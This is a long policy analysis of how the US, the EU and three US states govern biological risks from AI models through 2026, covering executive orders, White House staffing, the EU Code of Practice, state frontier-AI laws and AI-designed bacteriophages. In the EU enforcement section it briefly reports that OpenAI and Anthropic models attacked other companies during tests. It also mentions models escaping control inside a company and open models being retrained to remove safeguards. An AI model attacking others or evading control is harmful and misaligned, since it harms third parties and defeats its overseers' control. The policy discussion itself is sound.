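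In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule all the tasks due within 270 days. This was the government's assessment of its own work, and a task could count as complete once a document existed. However, two of the main products for biology are public, the screening framework and the National Academies study, which came out in March 2025.

President Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duty for developers, but it could not undo work that agencies had finished or paid for. The screening framework stayed in place until May, when Trump ordered a replacement.

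Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, dealt more directly with testing. It applied mainly to the government rather than to companies, according to the entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) listed the memorandum's tasks on biology. The Department of Energy had 270 days to create a pilot programme with the expertise and facilities for classified biological tests. Homeland Security had to supply information about threats and help other agencies interpret the results. Five named departments and agencies, along with any others building AI systems on biological data, had 240 days to support projects such as new screening tools.

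Classified testing would let officials with security clearances examine the alarming details that companies leave out of their published red-teaming results. But both deadlines fell several months into the Trump administration, and it is unclear whether the Department of Energy ever set up the pilot. A classified programme could be running without any public sign of it.

Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, concerns dangerous pathogen research rather than AI. It set OSTP deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new policies, and OSTP missed all three, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The research policy came out about ten months late, and the DNA-screening policy took longer still. The third task was a strategy for research without federal funding, including DNA screening in the laboratories that do it. The DNA-screening policy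 of November 2026 does not cover those laboratories, so at least that part of the third task remains undone.

AI entered this work through the research policy. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a provision under which OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including research done entirely on computers. The provision gives OSTP, a White House office, a continuing role on the subject, but it commits the group only to monitoring and does not specify what should happen if the group finds something alarming.

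The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is mostly about removing obstacles to AI development, but its biosecurity section has three measures. Institutions with federal research funding should buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. OSTP should bring government and industry together to work out how suppliers can share data about suspicious customers. CAISI should build and update tests of national security risks, with help from other agencies. In its guide to the plan, the Center for Health Security recommends that NIST choose an outside body to receive and analyse suppliers' reports. It also suggests that NIST accredit such bodies to ensure that they protect customers' privacy.

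The plan has no deadlines. Its first measure did not come until the DNA policy of November 2026, but testing moved sooner. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

### The June 2026 order

By then the administration had become more interested in what new models could do, mainly because of concerns about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), a report by NPR, describes the alarm this caused in Washington and how the White House changed course. An early draft of the resulting order gave the government up to 90 days to review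 a model before release. The White House called off a signing planned for May, and Trump said he worried the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days.

The full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about cybersecurity from beginning to end. Its first set of tasks concerns the defence of government computers and a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can share and fix software flaws. The next section sets up the testing of AI models, in three steps:

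- Agencies develop a classified process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models".
- The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer of a covered model may, if it wishes, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

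Trump also specified that nothing in that section lets agencies require a licence or permit for a new model. In the section on crime, he told the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into or damage computers.

The order does not mention biology, pathogens, toxins or chemical weapons. Its closest reference to health is to rural hospitals, as organisations whose computers need better protection. It names no role for the Department of Health and Human Services.

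A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so its developer would have no reason under the June order to offer early access. Most biological AI tools fall outside the order for the same reason. The gap is smaller for the leading general-purpose models, which tend to be strong in both fields. CAISI can test those models for biological risks under its own agreements with developers, but those agreements are voluntary too. Access under the order also comes with conditions on use, so a developer could insist that testers look only at cyber capability.

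Agencies carried out the cyber tasks fairly quickly. Trump had allowed 30 days for the clearinghouse, and by mid-July the administration had set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws they find. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, on its membership, which includes developers of open-source models. Biology had no equivalent group then. Around that time, OSTP published a research policy that had been due the previous September.

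### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next White House document on AI safety, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did mention biology. Trump and the leaders of major technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reproduces its four commitments. In the first, companies promise internal controls to monitor their models during training and use "around areas like cyber security, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They also promise an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee both.

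Accounts differ on who signed the accord. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), counts six companies, while RedState lists executives from eight, including Amazon and Microsoft. Either way, the signatories are mostly companies that build general-purpose models or supply computing power. Universities and small companies that release biological AI tools did not take part.

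The four commitments refer to "biosecurity" only by name. None of them defines a dangerous level of biological capability or specifies what a company must do when a model reaches it. Auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A filter that blocks very few dangerous requests could therefore pass the audit if the company had designed it that way. The auditors report to the board committee, so the government has no role in checking the controls.

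Outsiders could still check compliance with part of the Accord, because each company could easily name its auditor and board committee. The quality of the biological controls is much harder to judge without common standards. According to Crowell & Moring, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish these standards, although the firm warns that cooperation among competitors may raise antitrust problems. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but sets no date.

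*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump's Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order assigns no work on biology, but it could affect biology indirectly because Trump also asked his science adviser to draft a new legal definition. The current definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. That includes programs that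 predict protein shapes. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most powerful models, laws that used it might no longer cover small biological tools.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from a health or science agency. They must consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but Trump's list does not specifically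 mention biologists or public health officials.

The Force could still take up biology, because its remit covers AI risks in general and Clayton oversees the agencies that collect intelligence on weapons. His own office may be less able to help than it once was, because reorganisations broke up parts of it that worked on biological threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The White House's main action on biology that autumn, the DNA policy of 5 November, came from the May 2025 order, not the Force.

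### Who works on biosecurity

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, three former officials told the Washington Post. They coordinated agencies and gave scientific advice to senior officials. About half of them may have worked in the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which NOTUS reports had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. Congress created that office after COVID-19 to coordinate the response to major outbreaks.

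The team shrank quickly after Trump returned. The pandemic office was empty by mid-2025, after the Biden staff left and Gerald Parker, whom Trump had appointed to run it, resigned. In July, Katherine Eban reported in the health news service STAT that the biosecurity directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main body for coordinating security policy, was down to one part-time employee. hogvet51's *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness* reprints her findings. Three of the Post's sources said that at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

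The former officials described those who did the work afterwards as a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject and an Air Force doctor. The officials spoke anonymously, and some had worked for both presidents. Former officials may overrate the offices they staffed, and the exact figure of 30 is hard to check. However, an April 2026 workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal weapons laboratory, supports the general picture. It lists the White House's central coordinating function among the institutions that had stood down (CGSR, 2026).

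The White House did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. An official replied instead that the administration was strengthening Biden's DNA screening policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited despite the number of staff who had worked on it. The official wrote that the administration had a "clear and ongoing" commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks and had been developing policy for more than a year. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, defends the administration more broadly in *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, writing that on the first day of his second term Trump ordered the NSC to strengthen biosecurity. O'Brien blames Biden's officials for mismanaging the national stockpile of medical supplies but, like the White House official, does not dispute the account of how many people were left.

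The White House rebuilt some of its biosecurity staff in 2026. Sara Brenner, who had worked at the Food and Drug Administration, took over the pandemic office in early July, and the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were well qualified, but one objected that nobody can run such an office as "an army of one". A White House spokesperson said that three White House councils, including the NSC, were handling pandemic preparedness together, and that Brenner had come on loan from the health department to help with several current outbreaks. These are natural outbreaks, including a very large one of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and working on them leaves her little time for AI. There is no sign that the office had grown much by the autumn.

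In August, Politico reported a new White House initiative involving the cybersecurity office and a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions it alongside a series of briefings on biological risk that OpenAI had held with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Pairing the cyber office with the health department would have made sense, since the former had just built a working group with AI developers and the latter has expertise in biology. It is unclear what became of the initiative. The Accord's four commitments do not refer to it, and neither the cyber office nor the health department holds one of the four leading positions in the Super Intelligence Force.

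### Whether a central staff would help

In *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026), the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, supports the decision to move pandemic preparedness into the NSC, because a separate office had divided that work from the rest of biodefence. But it argues that too few people remain to do the combined job. It recommends that Trump put the national security adviser in charge, hire more NSC staff for biodefence and update the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which Biden last revised in 2022. It also calls for the FBI to get better at tracing the source of an attack.

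The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, now based at the Atlantic Council, made the proposal for the national security adviser in 2024, before the cuts, when the White House team was near its largest. The commission wanted Congress to write the adviser's role into law and add a deputy to run things day to day, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). Adding a deputy addresses the objection that a national security adviser busy with wars will rarely have time for DNA screening.

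A coordinator also needs a way to make agencies cooperate. The Republic of Agora (2026) republished a proposal for a White House Office of Biopreparedness inside the NSC, with authority to fit the agencies' separate biodefence budgets into one plan. Without a say in their budgets, a coordinator can call meetings and remind agencies of deadlines, but those with other priorities can put the work off. The same proposal would create a unit for biological threats under the director of national intelligence, which would give the coordinator a source of warnings.

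Missed deadlines are the best evidence that the lack of staff matters. Biden's officials wrote a DNA screening framework in six months. Trump's officials took 18 months to replace it, although he had given them three months. One former official told NOTUS that the policies were late because the people responsible for them at the NSC and OSTP "keep turning over". This is plausible, since a policy that needs agreement from many agencies is delayed each time a new person has to learn about it. But this evidence compares only two cases, and it doesn't measure how strong the policies are. The administration says it was trying to write a stronger policy than Biden's, which would take longer with any number of staff.

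The administration argues more broadly that heavy rules would slow a technology the country needs, and that agencies can manage the risks by working with companies. The White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements, along with action against inconsistent state laws. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, Mondaq reports. He pointed to American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity as the alternative.

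Agency-led work has advantages. Specialists in agencies tend to stay when presidents change, whereas White House teams often leave with the president who hired them. CAISI signed its May 2026 testing agreements when the White House had almost nobody working on biosecurity. But some agency teams have also been cut back, which weakens an approach that relies on them. Besides the changes at the intelligence director's office, the Post reported that reorganisation had broken up parts of the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

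The administration's handling of cybersecurity is a stronger argument against leaving biosecurity to the agencies. For cybersecurity, it has a White House office with a director, an order that assigns each task to a named official, and a working group that includes the companies. None of this required licensing AI models. The administration therefore accepts central coordination where it considers a threat urgent, and such coordination is compatible with light regulation. The speed of the cyber work does not prove that biosecurity work would have moved as fast under the same arrangement, because forming a group is easier than writing a technical rule. A biosecurity staff would spend most of its time on the government's own work, such as making sure CAISI's findings reach the officials who write DNA policy.

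A law would not guarantee such a staff, because Congress can create a post but cannot make a president fill it or listen to the person who holds it. The pandemic office was established in statute and still stood empty for about a year. Lawmakers could at least make neglect visible by requiring the White House to name the official responsible for AI and biology and to report each missed deadline. The president could name that official without a new law, and the release of the Super Intelligence Force's report in early 2027 would be an early opportunity to do so.

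## Setting rules for developers of general-purpose AI models

The White House has relied mostly on voluntary agreements with AI companies, while the European Union and three American states have passed laws. California's law has applied since January 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's since August 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws cover the risk of a model helping with biological weapons, but they let each developer choose the level of biological ability that its models may not exceed. The developer must then write down that level, test its models against it and report the results.

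### Promises in Seoul and guidance in China

Much of this approach comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In a framework, a company explains which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and what it will do if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Ministers at the summit said one severe risk was that a model could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons.

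Nobody can enforce these promises, and each company sets its own thresholds. California's legislators later wrote in the preamble to their law that the major developers had made frameworks a normal practice, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public.

One of the 16 companies, Zhipu AI, is Chinese. The Chinese government appears to have addressed biological misuse of AI mainly through guidance. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework lists the risk that AI could help non-experts design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it carries no penalties. China's binding rules for chatbots and similar services deal mostly with content the public sees.

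### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety, from the abilities of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

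A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can meet their duties. A developer that does not sign must still comply and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

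The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* starts with identifying risks. Every developer that signs the code must assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do, so it applies both to novices who gain a basic ability and to experts who gain a greater one. The developer must also write scenarios describing how its model could contribute to such harm.

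Next, the developer tests the model. The Code lists question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials as example methods but does not require any particular one. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must be able to elicit at least as much capability from it as a realistic attacker could. The Code treats 20 working days or more as an appropriate period for most tests. A developer that allows only a few weeks cannot run a trial like the 2025 laboratory one, which took more than a year to set up, so most release decisions will rest on question sets and red-teaming.

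Evaluators with no financial dependence on the developer must also test the model. A developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The exception for a failed search could matter a lot in biology, because few organisations do this kind of testing.

The developer then compares the results with the risk tiers defined in its framework. The CBRN tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The developer must also estimate in the framework when a future model will reach the next tier, which encourages it to start building safeguards early. The developer may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.

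The obvious weakness is that a company is judging the safety of a product it wants to sell. It chooses both the tiers and the level of risk it will accept, so two developers could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions. But the Code gives the regulator some means of checking. The developer must justify its decision in writing and supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so the regulator can interpret the results for itself.

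Outside evaluators who study a model after its release can also publish their findings. The developer can delay publication by no more than 30 working days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. This gives evaluators more freedom than SecureBio has now, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review for the company. But developers may often be able to use the exception in biology, because the most alarming findings there are also the most useful to an attacker.

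If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, blocking dangerous questions and answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Biologists complain about these kinds of safeguards. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their preamble, which encourages ways of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

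That aim is not binding. The Code does not require developers to count the legitimate questions their filters block, but a developer whose filters let too much through risks a fine. This gives companies a reason to block too much. The Commission could reduce the imbalance with little effort by asking each developer how often its filters wrongly block questions, which Anthropic evidently already measures.

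The developer must send a Model Report by the day of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report first. The developer publishes at most a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

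After release, the developer must still report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, other serious harm to health within 15 days, and theft of the model within five days. It must also update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

### How the Commission can enforce the rules

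The Commission's enforcement powers under the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and information (Article 91). It can also test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code (Article 92). If a test raises serious concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk (Article 93). The same article lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

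The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply. The Commission cannot enforce the rules on them until August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

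The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. It asked developers how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions went to about 10 companies and a separate set on copyright went to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law. On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

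Cybersecurity has dominated this early work. After OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was asked in September what the EU could do. He replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Virkkunen described biological weapons as a more serious risk for the future.

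Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is less strict and allows a model with dangerous abilities to be sold if the developer can show that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Taken literally, Virkkunen's rule would penalise companies for reporting dangerous test results and give an advantage to those that tested less thoroughly.

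### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

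Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definition. The people harmed can therefore include the seriously injured, so a toxin attack could qualify even if few victims died.

The definition excludes the risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exception resembles the sceptics' argument that models only repeat what a search engine can find. It clearly covers a model that copies out a published article, but probably not one that finds the mistake in a novice's failed experiment. Even if every fact in the model's answer is public, no existing source gives that person the same advice, though a court might still have to decide whether the exception applies.

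All three laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the main terms.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
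| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds, what safeguards it uses and how it involves outside assessors. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the results. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, stop employees who work on safety from reporting a serious danger, or punish them for doing so. Developers with lower revenue have some of the same duties if their models are large enough, but the penalty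 clause covers only large developers.

California's law allows a company to weaken its framework without an official's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their biological thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2026, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can enforce only the promises that remain in the framework.

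Enforcement also depends on someone discovering a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because the law gives no state office the power to test a model. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales.

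Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to make large AI developers pay for an independent audit every year. New York's legislators had considered requiring audits but left them out of the final RAISE Act, along with whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

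The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the law rather than whether its model is safe, so a company with a weak biological threshold could pass, as it could under the audits in the White House accord. But an auditor could catch a company that promised a filter and never switched it on, which outsiders would struggle to discover.

Each law covers any developer whose model people in that state can use, wherever the developer is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws exclude specialised biological tools of any size, because a covered model must have broad training data and general-purpose output.

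### Congress and the attempts to override state law

No federal law imposes comparable duties. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed California's maximum after five days.

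Other senators have proposed government testing. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced an earlier bill in December 2024. It dealt specifically with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and would have created a review office in the Department of Commerce, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The Schatz and Hawley bills will also expire in January 2027 unless they are enacted first.

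Some politicians want Congress to block state rules so that companies do not face a different law in each state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed multiyear ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 several months later. No federal statute or court ruling appears to have displaced any of the three laws so far.

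California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict. A federal law could therefore replace the three sets of state reports with one, which would reduce paperwork without reducing safety. But Congress might instead cancel the state duties and impose weaker ones or none.

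### A worked example: releasing a model above a biological threshold

Suppose a large American developer plans to release a new model on its own servers in February 2027. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the company has signed the EU's Code. The company's tests show that the model could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon, which puts it above a threshold in the company's framework.

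A company whose model falls under the EU's rules on systemic risk must notify the European Commission. Its safety framework describes, at least broadly, the safeguards required for the model's risk tier. The company puts them in place, tests whether people can get around them, brings in an outside evaluator and assesses the risk again. If it still finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot release the model in the EU without breaking its commitments. Otherwise, it can release the model without waiting for approval, and it sends the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release. Officials can ask questions, run their own tests or seek the model's withdrawal.

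In California, the company has to publish its transparency report on its website by release day, including a summary of the biological assessment and of any outside evaluators' role. It can remove details that would endanger the public, but it has to explain why. It doesn't have to send the state government a copy. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models. These summaries concern dangers such as a model escaping control inside the company, so they may not cover what a customer could do with it.

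A developer publishes much the same information in New York as in California, since New York copied most of California's requirements. The office that oversees New York's RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Neither state requires a developer to withhold a model because it has crossed a threshold, but both can act if the developer broke its own framework or misled the public.

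The US federal government does not require developers to tell anyone about biological risks from their models. Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the September accord and the review under the June 2026 order are all voluntary, and the review covers only cyber capabilities.

The rules differ more when something goes wrong. If police arrested a man in May who had used the model to plan a toxin attack but had not yet hurt anybody, the EU's Code would treat this as a near miss. If the incident undermined the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company would have to update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office. California requires a report on this kind of misuse only when a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, so the company would probably not have to report the arrest there. New York's rule is likely to have the same effect.

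If the attack had gone ahead and killed three people, the company would have had to notify the EU within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. It would have been less clear whether California's 15-day rule applied, because the law defines a catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 casualties but does not specify how many people an actual attack must harm. State legislators could settle the question by requiring companies to report any serious attempt to use a model for a biological weapon, which would also warn officials before anybody died.

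### When anyone can download the model

All of this assumes that the company keeps the model on its own servers. If it lets people download the model instead, the American state laws require only the same report, even though the company cannot undo the release.

The EU is stricter. Arab48 notes that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the safety rules. Under the Code, safeguards must suit the way the developer releases the model and hold up when someone retrains it to answer forbidden questions. RAND found that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a developer whose model had crossed a biological threshold would struggle to show that an open release was acceptable. The Code suggests keeping the model's parameters private at first, which gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

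The Commission can ask a developer to recall an openly released model, but the developer could only take down its own copy. Europe also cannot prevent a release by a foreign company that does no business there, and people in Europe could still download that model. The developer's decision before release therefore matters most.

An open release can also loosen the security rules for other companies. Under the Code, a developer need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available for download. This exemption makes some sense, because a thief would generally gain little from the weaker model. However, the Code does not specify that the comparison must cover each risk separately. A model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology, and therefore worth stealing for someone planning an attack. The AI Office could close this gap by issuing guidance that the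 exemption applies only if the downloadable model is also at least as capable in biology.

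## Overseeing biological AI tools, data and dangerous research

The laws in California, New York and Illinois exclude specialised biological tools, and the EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models. A university laboratory can therefore publish a model that designs viral genomes without notifying any of the offices that receive reports about new chatbots. Governments could instead regulate access to the tools, the data used to train them, or the laboratory work of building their designs. So far the United States has acted mainly on laboratory work.

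### Why rules for large models miss biological tools

Computing power and revenue are poor guides to what a model trained on DNA can do. Evo 2, developed by the Arc Institute and its partners, is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its largest version was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at the Belfer Center. The version that researchers later used to design viruses has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each letter of training data), training that version would have taken about 4 × 10²³ operations even if it had used all 9.3 trillion letters. The threshold in the state laws is 10²⁶ operations, about 250 times as many.

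Many developers of biological AI tools are academic groups that have no compliance staff and traditionally publish their code and models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards.

A government could instead base its rules on the kind of data a model is trained on. President Biden's 2023 order did this by setting a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but no comparable federal rule has replaced it. Such a rule needs to define the models it covers carefully. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines biological AI models as those trained on substantial amounts of biological data, including images. A law with this definition would also cover a program that only analyzes images of microscope slides.

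Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to let a federal regulator cover smaller models if they exceed a set level of biological ability or were trained on biological data. Ability is the better test because it concerns what somebody could do with the model, but it is harder to measure. Question sets written for chatbots are of little use for a model that outputs DNA sequences.

### Sixteen working viruses

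Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and an earlier model, Evo 1, to design the 16 bacteria-killing viruses. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reported generating thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, of which 16, or about 5%, worked. A mixture of the new phages overcame resistance in two strains of *E. coli*, while a mixture of similar natural phages did not. Doctors might eventually use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

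The AI models produced working variations on a natural phage called ΦX174. The new viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones, according to *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* in Scientific American. This is far from inventing a virus with no close relative, and because the success rate was low, researchers still relied heavily on laboratory testing to find the designs that worked.

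As safeguards, the researchers chose ΦX174, which does not infect people, and a harmless laboratory strain as its bacterial host. Scientists have studied ΦX174 so thoroughly that they could recognise anything unusual in the new designs. The models' developers had also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2 performed poorly on proteins from human viruses as a result. King and colleagues also call for expert oversight throughout the design process, according to Drug Target Review.

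These precautions were all voluntary, and leaving out data works only if nobody adds it back later. Evo 1's developers had also withheld some viral data, but they published the model openly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that other researchers then retrained it on viral data, which made it significantly better at predicting traits such as virulence. A government that wants this safeguard to last has to control who can download the model, who can obtain the data, or both.

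### Managed access and checks before release

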